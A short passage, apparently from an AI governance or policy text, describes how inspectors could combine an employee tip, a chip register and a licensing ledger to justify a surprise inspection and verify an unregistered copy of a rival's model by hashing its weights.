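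Inspectors could also use the methods together. Suppose an employee reports that a company is running an unregistered copy of a rival's model at a particular site. The chip register lists 40 chips there, enough to run the model, and the ledger records no permission for the copy. That would justify a surprise inspection, where inspectors could hash the weights on the company's servers or compare them with the registered sample. The tip gives them a reason to choose that site, and the ledger lets them check any claim that the company has a licence without having to ask the rival.
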